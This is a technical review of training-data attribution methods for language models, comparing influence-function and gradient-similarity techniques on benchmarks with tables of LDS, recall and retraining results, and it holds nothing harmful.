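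The language experiment used a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on 232,585 sequences of Wikipedia text. The weights were learned on 523 further sequences and tested on 487 others. The linear datamodelling scores come from 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data. The tail-patch test takes one training step on the 128 highest-ranked examples together. LoGra, one of the methods tested, compresses each layer's activations and output gradients separately before multiplying them. TracIn here uses only the final checkpoint, so it is Grad-Dot on compressed gradients.

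| Method | LDS, unweighted | LDS, learned weights | Tail-patch (%), unweighted | Tail-patch (%), learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.063 | 0.092 | 4.66 | 5.60 |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 0.146 | 7.77 | 7.88 |
| LoGra | 0.114 | 0.129 | 6.34 | 6.54 |
| EK-FAC | 0.151 | 0.183 | 5.54 | 6.09 |

Learning a weight for each layer improved every method's scores on both measures, and TracIn's rose by the largest proportion. But weighted TracIn still scored lower on the LDS than unweighted EK-FAC, so the layer weights were not a substitute for the curvature correction. The gains were modest in absolute terms. On Llama 3 8B, the weights raised TracIn's tail-patch score from 0.04 to 0.65 per cent and LoGra's from 1.78 to 1.92 per cent. This test assumed that the model's training data included a public collection of web text.

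### Selecting components or compressing the gradient

A cruder approach uses the gradients of only some model components and discards the rest. In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner (2025) compared this with random projection, which compresses the full gradient. He used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters and had another model paraphrase the fine-tuning examples. The test was to match each paraphrase to its original by the cosine similarity of their loss gradients. Components were selected greedily, by adding the one that improved accuracy most at each step.

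The selected subsets often held less than 5 per cent of the model's weights and came largely from the feed-forward blocks and the query and output matrices of the attention layers. They identified the originals more accurately than either the random projection or the full gradient did. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), a paper version of the thesis, reports the same ranking and finds that selection also takes less compute.

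Part of the gradient can beat the whole on this test because the test measures how well a method matches the same content in different words. Components that respond to wording add noise to that task, even if they contribute to what a training step does. Random projection preserved the overall geometry of the full gradient better, which matters more for estimating the step's effect.

The thesis also tested queries that the model had generated, which are closer to real attribution. Components of every size did well on paraphrases, but the average accuracy of single components on generated text stayed near 0.2, the level of random guessing. A component's success with paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that it can trace the model's own outputs.

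### Do layer choices carry over?

The best evidence on whether layer choices carry over comes from image generation. Li, Le and colleagues learned layer weights on a collection of paintings and a set of cartoon images, then applied each dataset's weights to the other. For all five attribution methods they used, this gave a higher LDS on both datasets than using no weights. On the paintings, TracIn scored 0.176 without weights, 0.202 with weights learned on the cartoons and 0.220 with weights learned on the paintings. Using weights learned for another attribution method usually helped too, but it sometimes lowered the score of the strongest method.

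The weights carried over much less well from tracing one feature of a picture to tracing another. In another experiment, each generated picture combined a subject, a style and a background, which the model had learned from separate training images. Without weights, 19 per cent of the ten top-ranked images matched the subject and 62 per cent matched the style. Weights learned for subjects raised subject matches to 51 per cent but cut style matches to 31 per cent. A layer that works well for tracing a picture's style can therefore be a poor choice for tracing its subject.

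Li, Le and colleagues did not test such transfers in language models. RepT's results at different depths suggest a similar dependence, since the choice of layer mattered more for factual errors than for harmful answers. Anyone who has chosen a layer using one kind of behaviour should check it again on examples with known sources before using it for another.

### A benchmark with invented facts

The choice of tokens can matter as much. RepT uses vectors from only two tokens, and Li and colleagues found that pooling the vectors of all the tokens made the method perform worse. Gradient scores for whole documents normally pool by adding up or averaging every token's contribution. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to find out how such scores fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so that it could have learned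 each fact only from the documents stating it.

In the Function Bindings task, each fact is about an invented function that returns the same invented answer for every input. For example, f7 might always return v7. The training documents present this fact in seven styles, including tutorials, test files and cheat sheets, and average about 240 tokens. They never use the phrase "the output of" or an input between 1 and 100, but the query uses both, asking the model to complete "The output of f7(67) is".

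Distractors copy the query's wording. Each document about f7 has a distractor such as "The output of g7(12) is v7", which concerns a different function but ends in the same answer. In the other task, Rule Routings, the model learns invented sorting rules, such as one that sends luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue and other luggage to the Cedar queue. The queries in this task use new nouns, new combinations of properties and new phrasing, and there are no distractors.

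Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the number of facts from 25 to 100, and whether distractors were included. Their main results use 50 facts and three orderings of the training data. They measured recall as the share of a fact's $N$ documents that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked documents. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

TRAK's recall on Function Bindings fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and Grad-Dot's never exceeded 0.12. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and EK-FAC's to an average of 0.06. On Rule Routings, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25, which only counts shared words, scored 1.00 on both tasks without distractors and between 0.89 and 1.00 with them. The task suits BM25 because the name "f7" appears in the query and in every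 document about that function.

Compression causes some of the sharp drop in TRAK's recall. The standard version reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and its recall at 50 documents per fact was 0.07. With about 127,000 numbers, recall still fell steadily as the number of documents per fact rose, but only from 0.97 to 0.51. The fall could also partly reflect fewer passes over each document. Every model without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50.

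RepSim did badly throughout, with average recalls of 0.10 on Function Bindings, 0.00 with distractors and 0.14 on Rule Routings. It almost always ranked the distractors above the supporting documents. This is expected because RepSim compares activations at the last token, and a distractor ends in nearly the same words as the query.

### Dilution

To see where the gradient scores went wrong, Yu and colleagues used the outer-product formula to split each document's score among its tokens. The evidence for a fact was concentrated in a few tokens, and the standard score averaged them with hundreds of others, a problem the researchers call dilution.

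Suppose a document of 240 tokens has four tokens that each score 3 for the query, while the other 236 average zero. The document's average score is 0.05. A 12-token distractor with one token that scores 1.2 and the rest zero averages 0.1, so it ranks higher despite its weaker evidence. Summing the scores instead would put the document ahead, 12 to 1.2. But if the scores of the 236 irrelevant tokens varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, their sum would typically be about 15 away from zero, enough to hide the relevant tokens' total of 12.

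Yu and colleagues counter dilution by scoring each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. Both texts in the example then have the same divisor, and the document scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.12.

### Why cross-entropy mutes confident tokens

Selecting the top tokens works only if the relevant ones have high scores, and the usual loss can prevent this. At a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, known as cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which compares the token's probability with that of all the alternatives together. The gradients of the two losses are

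$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{NLO}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p} - \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)},$$

and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{NLO}}.$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients for a token point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is only $1-p$ times as long, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. At $p = 0.99$, that is 1 per cent of the length. With respect to the model's output scores, the log-odds gradient has a length between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, however confident the model is.

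The factor $1-p$ makes sense for training, because a model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts, but in attribution it hides what the model has learned best. If the model has learned from a document to write "v7" after "f7 returns" with near certainty, the "v7" token contributes almost nothing to that document's score. Grad-Dot misses fully learned examples for the same reason.

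Earlier checkpoints helped only a little in CATT, though they should help because they date from before the model had learned the fact. TracIn with eight checkpoints averaged 0.21 on Function Bindings without distractors, compared with 0.07 for Grad-Dot. Both methods reached at least 0.99 with the log-odds.

The new loss also changed which tokens ranked highest. Under cross-entropy, the answer token was among the ten highest-ranked tokens in a Function Bindings document 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as expected by chance. Under the log-odds, it was there 5 to 11 times as often as expected by chance. For one query in Rule Routings, the names of the items scored highest under cross-entropy, and a supporting document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under the log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the same document ranked 12th.

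### Results with both changes

Yu and colleagues illustrate the two remedies with Grad-Dot on a model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Recall was 0.01 with the standard score. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, and switching to the log-odds while keeping every token raised it to 0.35. Making both changes raised it to 1.00.

Each change alone works better on this model than on average. Averaged over all the models trained with distractors, the four figures are 0.00, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.99, so neither change does much alone. Without distractors, though, the log-odds alone were enough to reach 0.99. Across all tasks and dataset sizes, the two changes together raised recall by 72 percentage points for Grad-Dot and by 35 for TrackStar, with four other methods in between.

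The next table compares the dot product with the cosine. The figures are average recalls with 50 facts.

| Task | Loss | Dot product, average over tokens | Dot product, sum over tokens | Cosine of whole gradients | Dot product, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function Bindings | Cross-entropy | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Function Bindings | Log-odds | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Function Bindings with distractors | Cross-entropy | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
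| Function Bindings with distractors | Log-odds | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Rule Routings | Cross-entropy | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rule Routings | Log-odds | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Under cross-entropy, both the cosine and the dot product fail. Under the log-odds, they differ only when there are distractors. In that case the cosine does far better than the averaged dot product but only about half as well as the summed one. Averaging favours distractors because it divides their scores by 12 and a supporting document's by about 240. The cosine beats the averaged dot product because it is the same for a sum as for an average, which removes this bias towards short texts. Xia and colleagues used the cosine in LESS because of the same bias. The cosine's results also varied widely with the order of the training data.

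TrackStar benefited least when there were distractors, reaching only 0.13 with both changes. Yu and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that its normalisation favours short documents and that selecting the top tokens does not correct this. Their version also lacked the optimiser correction and the mixed curvature, which suppresses passages that only match a query's template. The full method might therefore have handled the distractors better.

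The benchmark is built on the assumption that the distractors don't influence the answers, which may not be true. Training on a line that ends in "v7" after "The output of g7(12) is" teaches the model to write "v7" in almost the same context as the query, so it may also make that answer more likely for f7. A highly ranked distractor counts as an error under recall even if the model would have answered differently without training on it.

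### When the log-odds could hurt

Chang and colleagues' experiment with TRAK suggests the opposite. On facts from pretraining, the ranking was far better with the factor $1-p$ at each token than with one average factor for the whole text. The results may differ because the models had learned their documents to different degrees.

In CATT, the models had almost memorised the supporting documents. With distractors, the average value of $1-p$ over such a document was below 0.01, so the models predicted nearly every token confidently, including those that stated the fact. The distractors averaged 0.17 to 0.20. TRAK's factor therefore gave them at least roughly 20 times the weight of the supporting documents, which is why TRAK failed completely on them. The training was severe enough to damage the models' general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, the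 original model scored 49.5 per cent, and the fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested scored between 19.7 and 33.9.

A model that has seen its corpus only twice is probably most confident about ordinary continuations, such as the second half of a common phrase, and less sure of rare facts. In that case, the factor $1-p$ removes uninformative tokens, and using the log-odds would bring them back. CATT therefore supports the log-odds most directly for fine-tuned models that have thoroughly memorised their examples.

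### A test by retraining

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the log-odds identify documents that change the model's behaviour. They used FTRACE-TREx, a collection of about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples labelled with the facts they state. After fine-tuning mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, they chose 50 facts it had learned from this data and used each method to rank the training examples for every fact. They then removed the 11,522 top-ranked examples, the same number as are labelled as stating the 50 facts, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest.

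Models retrained with nothing removed answered an average of 86 per cent of the 50 questions correctly. The table shows by how many percentage points each removal lowered accuracy. For the gradient methods, the figures are averages over eight retrainings.

| Examples removed | Accuracy lost on the 50 facts | Share of the labelled examples removed | Accuracy lost on other facts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
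| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% | 4 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% | 12 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% | 11 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 46 | 28% | 14 |
| Grad-Dot, as published | 7 | 8% | 3 |
| Grad-Dot, log-odds and top ten tokens | 23 | 18% | 8 |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% | 2 |
| All labelled examples | 9 | 100% | 1 |

For TRAK, the new loss made the drop in accuracy almost five times as large. With the log-odds already in use, selecting the top ten tokens changed the result by at most six points in either direction. This effect may be small because the examples are single sentences, which leaves less text to dilute the evidence. It may also be small because Yu and colleagues scored only the answer tokens as targets, leaving out formatting tokens that occur in every example and that the model predicts almost perfectly. Under the log-odds, those tokens would otherwise have counted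 at nearly full weight.

Deleting every labelled example lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while deleting EK-FAC's selection, which included just over a quarter of them, lowered it by 46. The examples that most affect the model's answers therefore mostly don't state the facts. Many of them seem to teach a general pattern, such as what sort of answer fits a question about a birthplace, because accuracy also fell on other facts of the same kind. Accuracy on other kinds of facts changed by at most 4 points. If recall of the labelled examples were the only measure, BM25 would look like the best method by a wide margin.

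### Choosing the number of tokens

The two changes are easy to add to most gradient methods. In CATT, the gradients used the new loss, while EK-FAC's curvature estimate was still based on cross-entropy. Computing separate scores for every token added about 45 per cent to EK-FAC's running time on a collection of 2,500 documents. TRAK's usual random projection mixes all the positions, so TRAK needs a layer-by-layer version before it can use top tokens.

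Every query in CATT has a one-token answer, which Yu and colleagues list as a limitation. With one token, changing the query's loss multiplies its gradient by a single number without changing the ranking. In a longer response, using the log-odds would also change the relative weight of the query's tokens. An investigator would then have to decide whether "the" should count as much as "Na" when the model is confident in both.

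The investigator must also choose how many tokens to keep. On Function Bindings, recall stayed high over a wide range of small values. On Rule Routings, the best value was larger because more of each document's tokens mattered. With ten tokens, the best gradient method, EK-FAC, still found only 55 per cent of the supporting documents. Yu and colleagues could see which values worked because they knew the right documents in advance. An investigator without such labels can't tune the number this way, and Yu and colleagues suggest that future methods set it separately for each document.

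## How far is the score from the true effect of an example?

Even with well-chosen layers, tokens and loss, a gradient score only estimates the effect of a training example. It approximates the curved path of training with a straight line, usually ignores the optimiser, and often relies on compressed gradients from a single checkpoint. Each shortcut adds an error, and researchers have measured most of these errors separately.

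### Fragile estimates and a different question

For linear models, influence functions agree closely with leave-one-out retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, made the same comparison for neural networks and found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, whether training penalised large weights, and the test example.

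Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, split the gap between the estimate and retraining into five parts:

1. **Warm start.** Retraining begins from fresh weights, but the influence function describes a change that begins from the finished ones.
2. **Proximity.** The damping term holds the weights near their old values. Retraining has no such restraint.
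3. **Non-convergence.** The formula assumes that training reached a minimum. If it stopped earlier, more training would move the weights even with no example removed.
4. **Linearisation.** The formula replaces the model's true response with a straight line.
5. **Solver error.** For large models, the product of the inverse curvature and the gradient is itself an approximation.

The two-weight model from earlier shows how large the warm-start gap can be. Training on its only example moved the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and cut the query's loss from 0.5 to 0.125. If we retrain from (0, 0) without the example, the loss stays at 0.5, but if we continue from (0.5, 0.5) without it, the loss stays at 0.125 because no examples remain to change the weights.

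In Bae and colleagues' neural networks, the warm start, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the gap. They concluded that influence functions are a good answer to a question other than leave-one-out. Let $f(x_i, \theta)$ be the model's output on training example $i$, and let $D$ measure how far two outputs differ. (For a language model, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities.) Starting from the finished weights $\hat\theta$, find the weights that minimise

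$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, f(x_i,\hat\theta)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,|\theta-\hat\theta|^2 .$$

The middle term rewards the model for predicting $z$ badly. The other two terms penalise changes in its outputs on the training data and in its weights. We want to know how much the query's loss changes when we make the trained model forget $z$ under these penalties. Both penalties are smallest at $\hat\theta$, so it doesn't matter whether training had converged. Near $\hat\theta$, their combined curvature is $G + \lambda I$, the matrix that Grosse and colleagues use in place of the Hessian.

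Bae and colleagues argue that answering this question is enough to find influential or mislabelled examples. But someone who wants to know whether a model trained without the silver pairs would have written "Ag" needs the retraining effect.

### Linearisation and the optimiser

Deng, Hu and colleagues measured the errors from linearising and from ignoring the optimiser. They skipped one example at one training step, replayed the remaining steps with the same data in the same order, and recorded the change in the final loss on a query. The runs with and without the example share their random choices, so the skipped example causes almost all of the difference in loss.

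They compared these true changes with two estimates. One is the formula by Hara and colleagues given earlier, which tracks an example's effect through every later step but assumes plain gradient descent. The other, AdamW-influence, also tracks the effect through the optimiser's running averages. All the models were trained with AdamW. The table gives the rank correlation of each estimate with the true changes.

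| Model and task | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent assumed | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
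| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Correcting for the optimiser raised the correlation by at least three-quarters in both language models. Linearisation causes most of the remaining error. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of training steps left, so both estimates nearly fail for the digit classifiers at a learning rate of 0.001. For examples seen in the last few steps, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate.

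The same trade-off appears when developers use influence scores to choose data during training. Deng, Hu and colleagues scored each candidate by its estimated effect on a validation loss $K$ steps later. A larger $K$ accounts for more of the later training but accumulates more error. For the fully connected network, the best of the four values of $K$ they tried was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

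TracIn leaves out the later steps, so the table doesn't measure its accuracy. The correlations for AdamW-influence are therefore not evidence that a plain gradient dot product is accurate.

### Curvature and checkpoints

The contribution of curvature can be measured by comparing two scores computed from the same gradients, one with the curvature correction and one without. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on Wikipedia text. To compute linear datamodelling scores (LDS), the paper trains five models on each of 100 random halves of the data and averages the outputs for each half.

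| Method | LDS | Storage | Time to score a batch of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |
| Grad-Dot, compressed gradients | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGra, the same gradients with curvature | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.394 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

Adding curvature raised the LDS more than fivefold and took one extra second per batch, after a preparation step shared by all queries. RepSim was indistinguishable from chance, so on this model activation similarity did not help predict the effect of removing training data at random.

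In Li, Le and colleagues' earlier experiment with layer weights, which used the same kind of model and data but one model per subset, EK-FAC had an LDS of only 0.151. By the formula of Vary and colleagues, averaging five models can raise a correlation by a factor of about 2.2 at most, so training noise explains much of the difference but not all of it. This noise makes LDS figures from separate papers hard to compare.

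The gain from curvature also varies between models. Nautival trained a small transformer from scratch through LoRA matrices and found that the dot product of compressed gradients already had a high LDS of 0.586, which correcting for curvature raised only slightly, to 0.641.

Researchers know less about the error from using few checkpoints. Extra checkpoints slightly improved recall in the benchmark with invented facts, but recall doesn't measure an example's effect. Nautival compared gradients collected throughout training with gradients from the final checkpoint and found them about equally good. That comparison used a single paired run and no significance test, so it cannot rule out a sizeable difference in longer training.

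### Compressing gradients

Methods for large models usually compress gradients by random projection, which multiplies each gradient of $p$ entries by the same $k \times p$ matrix $P$. The entries of $P$ are random, with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. Averaged over random draws of $P$, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the dot product of the originals.

Any particular $P$ introduces some error. If two gradients are at right angles, their true cosine is 0, but their compressed cosine varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. For $k = 4{,}096$, this is about 0.016.

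This matters more when an attribution method picks the best of many examples than when it scores a single pair. The largest of a million independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of a million unrelated examples reaches a cosine of about 0.08 by chance. If one relevant example has a true cosine of 0.05 with the query, about 700 of the million unrelated examples will score above 0.05, and the relevant one will probably rank hundreds of places down.

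Quadrupling the vector length $k$ only halves the noise. With 65,536 numbers, the size that TrackStar uses, the standard deviation is 0.004 and the highest score among a million unrelated examples is about 0.02. The example at 0.05 would then stand out. These figures assume that unrelated gradients are at right angles, but gradients of real texts share common directions, so unrelated examples usually score higher than this.

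Compression makes the problem of long gradients worse, because the noise it adds to a plain dot product is proportional to the lengths of both gradients. If gradients are compressed to 4,096 dimensions and the query gradient has length 1, the score of an unrelated example with a gradient of length 100 has a typical error of 1.6. This is larger than the true score of 1 for a perfectly aligned example with a gradient of length 1.

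Nautival bounds the worst-case error: for 100,000 gradients of length 1 compressed to 4,096 numbers, all the pairwise dot products will very probably be within 0.21 of their true values. Nautival describes rankings as reliable to within a "21% inner-product distortion", but the bound is an absolute error in the cosine, so an example whose true cosine is 0.05 could score anywhere from −0.16 to 0.26.

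The projection matrix can itself become too large. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, compressing the gradient to 4,096 numbers would take a matrix of 69 billion entries. LoGra avoids this by compressing the activations and the output gradients separately. Compressing each to 64 numbers takes only two matrices of 262,144 entries each.

Compressing the two factors separately adds more noise than a single projection when the query and the training example share one of them. Take two tokens with identical activations but output gradients at right angles. The true score is 0. The compressed activations still match, so all the noise comes from comparing the two compressed gradients, which have 64 numbers each. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, eight times that of a single projection to 4,096 numbers. Adding up many tokens and layers will average some of the noise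 away, but it affects texts that share a context and differ in what comes next, which an investigator often needs to tell apart.

In Li, Le and colleagues' measurements, LoGra became less accurate as it compressed gradients more. Its LDS was 0.312 when it shrank each side of every layer's gradient matrix by a factor of 8, 0.214 at a factor of 16, and 0.137 at a factor of 32.

LoRIF stores larger projections in less space. In GPT-2, a layer with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs has a gradient of 2.4 million entries. Projecting each dimension down to a quarter of its size leaves a 768 by 192 matrix, or 147,456 numbers. LoRIF approximates this matrix by the outer product of one column and one row, which have 960 numbers in total. The approximation would be exact for a single token. A text's gradient sums the contributions of many tokens, but a few outer products often account for most of it. LoRIF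 can store several columns and rows to keep more detail.

The curvature matrix also has to be compressed, since for vectors of 147,456 numbers it would occupy more than 80 gigabytes. LoRIF stores the curvature only along the directions in which the training gradients vary most, and uses just the damping constant $\lambda$ for every other direction. If no directions are stored, the score reduces to the dot product.

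With one column and one row per layer, LoRIF reached an LDS of 0.207 using 17 GiB of storage, while LoGra used 144 GiB to reach 0.214. With 32 columns and 32 rows per layer, LoRIF reached 0.343 using 511 GiB, compared with LoGra's 0.312 using 575 GiB. For a fixed amount of storage, storing a larger projection approximately raised the score more than storing a smaller one more exactly.

Retraining Olmo 3 7B on its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples was not feasible, so Li, Le and colleagues used the tail-patch test for that model instead. RepSim scored 0.14 per cent, Grad-Dot 0.41, LoGra 0.55 and LoRIF 0.99. LoRIF used well under half as much storage as LoGra. On this model, projection size mattered more than curvature.

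### Randomness in training

Some of the disagreement with retraining is nobody's error. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the expected squared error of an estimate $\hat f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(f),$$

where $f$ is the output of a model trained on a given subset, and the average runs over random starting weights and data orders. A better method can shrink the first term. The second stays the same, because no function of the data alone can predict what the random choices will do.

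An evaluator can average over many retrainings, or can hold the starting weights and the data order fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom call the second approach single-model attribution. It concerns what *this* model would have done with different data, which is usually what someone investigating a particular output wants to know. Fixing the weights and order also removes the variance they cause, so a perfect method could score 1.

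If the examples have weak effects and the evaluator doesn't control the randomness, the test can't distinguish good methods from bad. Nautival reports this problem with Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The best method had an LDS of about 0.07, and random scores had an LDS of −0.01. The estimated ceiling, which is the highest LDS any method could be expected to reach given the noise, was 0.167 with an uncertainty of 0.321.

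That uncertainty is twice the ceiling, so the experiment could not show that there was any effect to detect. Nautival attributes this to the pretrained model already having most of the features it needed and hardly depending on any single review. If so, the same will be true of much ordinary fine-tuning. A low LDS there is then little evidence of a method's quality, and an investigator may be looking for influential examples that do not exist.

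### Fidelity on larger language models

The most direct recent measurements come from *dattri-LLM*, which tested attribution methods on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model was trained with AdamW for one pass over 512 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. For each of 50 of these passages, the evaluators removed the passage from its batch, replayed the run and recorded the change in loss on 64 other passages. They switched off all randomness so that the runs differed only in the missing passage.

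The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and these changes, with the time to attribute all 64 queries on one B200 graphics processor. A dash means the method ran out of memory or disk space, or could not run with the model's own training software.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (19 min) | – | – |
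| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (21 min) | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (14 min) | 0.275 (7.8 hours) | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (7 min) | 0.402 (57 min) |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
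| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

(The versions of AdamW-influence with fewer entries average ten random selections from each layer's gradient.)

On GPT-2, AdamW-influence with full gradients did best, just ahead of MAGIC, while its reduced versions fell behind MAGIC and SOURCE. On the two larger models, even the reduced versions beat every other method that ran. AdamW-influence follows the training run, whereas EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished model. The test measures the effect of removing a passage from one step, so part of EK-FAC's shortfall arises because it estimates the different quantity that Bae and colleagues describe.

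The test does not include Grad-Dot or Grad-Cos. TrackStar, the method closest to them, came last on GPT-2. One likely reason is that it scales every vector to unit length, which discards part of the effect that the test measures.

SOURCE approximates an example's path through training with a few checkpoints and an average curvature for each stretch of the run. It did better than EK-FAC on GPT-2 but worse on Qwen, so using more checkpoints did not reliably help.

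All these runs lasted only 16 steps at a low learning rate, the conditions under which Deng, Hu and colleagues found linear estimates most accurate. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, so every method in the table would probably have a lower correlation there.

Li, Zhao and colleagues found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did poorly in most of their experiments. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse curvature, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and a weak link between changes in weights and changes in behaviour. They tested whether a method picks out examples known to be relevant, rather than whether it predicts a change in loss. Their results are still compatible with EK-FAC's rank correlation of 0.4 for OLMo, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about a sixth of the variation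 in the ranks.

### MAGIC: differentiating through training

MAGIC gives up almost every approximation described so far. Ilyas and Engstrom attach a weight $w_i$ to each training example, equal to 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. The final loss on the query is then a function $f(w)$ of all these weights, and MAGIC computes its exact derivative:

$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1).$$

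The method finds the derivatives by working backwards through the training run. It starts from the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights. At each earlier step, it reloads the model and optimiser state from that point, calculates how the examples in that batch affected the final loss, and passes the gradient back to the step before. The calculation accounts exactly for the optimiser, the curvature and every training step.

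MAGIC still makes one linear approximation, because it extrapolates from the derivative at $w_i = 1$ to $w_i = 0$. This causes little error when only a small share of the data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma 2B and retrained it without random 1 per cent subsets of its data. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. For an image classifier, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. MAGIC also correctly predicted the size of the change in loss, which the other methods could not do without rescaling.

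The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods. It fixes the starting weights and data order, so the target is the behaviour of one specific model, while TRAK and EK-FAC predict what a newly trained model would do on average.

MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of removed data rose to 20 per cent. Its success with random 1 per cent subsets doesn't guarantee success with targeted ones. Deleting all 100 silver pairs would remove the whole cause of a behaviour, a much larger change than deleting ten of the 1,000 pairs at random.

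Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Attributing a single answer from the silver model therefore takes three to five rounds of fine-tuning, compared with 1,000 for leave-one-out retraining. Attributing 1,000 answers takes several thousand rounds, and LoGra or LoRIF, which reuse stored gradients, would then need far less computation. MAGIC also needs a training run in which small changes to the data weights have smooth effects, and standard training often lacks this property. One remedy is to treat the first few hundred steps as part of the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the examples used in those steps.

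### STRIDE: simulating subsets with activations

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) use activations in *STRIDE* but do not compare them directly. They choose several hundred overlapping subsets of the training data and train a small "steering operator" for each, which is a matrix that turns the frozen model's activations into an adjustment to its output scores. Each operator should improve the model's predictions on its own subset and leave other predictions unchanged.

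For a new query, Dagli and colleagues apply the operators one at a time and record how much each lowers the loss. If $M$ is a table showing which examples belong to which subset, the recorded changes $y$ should satisfy $y \approx Mw$, where $w$ holds the influence of each example. There are far more examples than subsets (11.4 million examples and 1,000 subsets in their largest setting), so the equations have infinitely many solutions. They look for one in which nearly all the influences are zero, a technique called compressive sensing.

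STRIDE was tested on language models pretrained from scratch. For a model with 1.38 billion parameters, it had an LDS of 0.167, compared with 0.114 for LoGra and 0.074 for a method that compares activations. STRIDE took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 52 for LoGra. The next table gives the LDS for Qwen2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning on three instruction datasets. In the table, AirRep is a trained model that scores the similarity of texts.

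| Method | Alpaca | Tulu | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| TracIn | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.148 |
| LESS | 0.096 | 0.130 | 0.164 |
| LoGra | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| AirRep | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| STRIDE | 0.243 | 0.161 | 0.193 |

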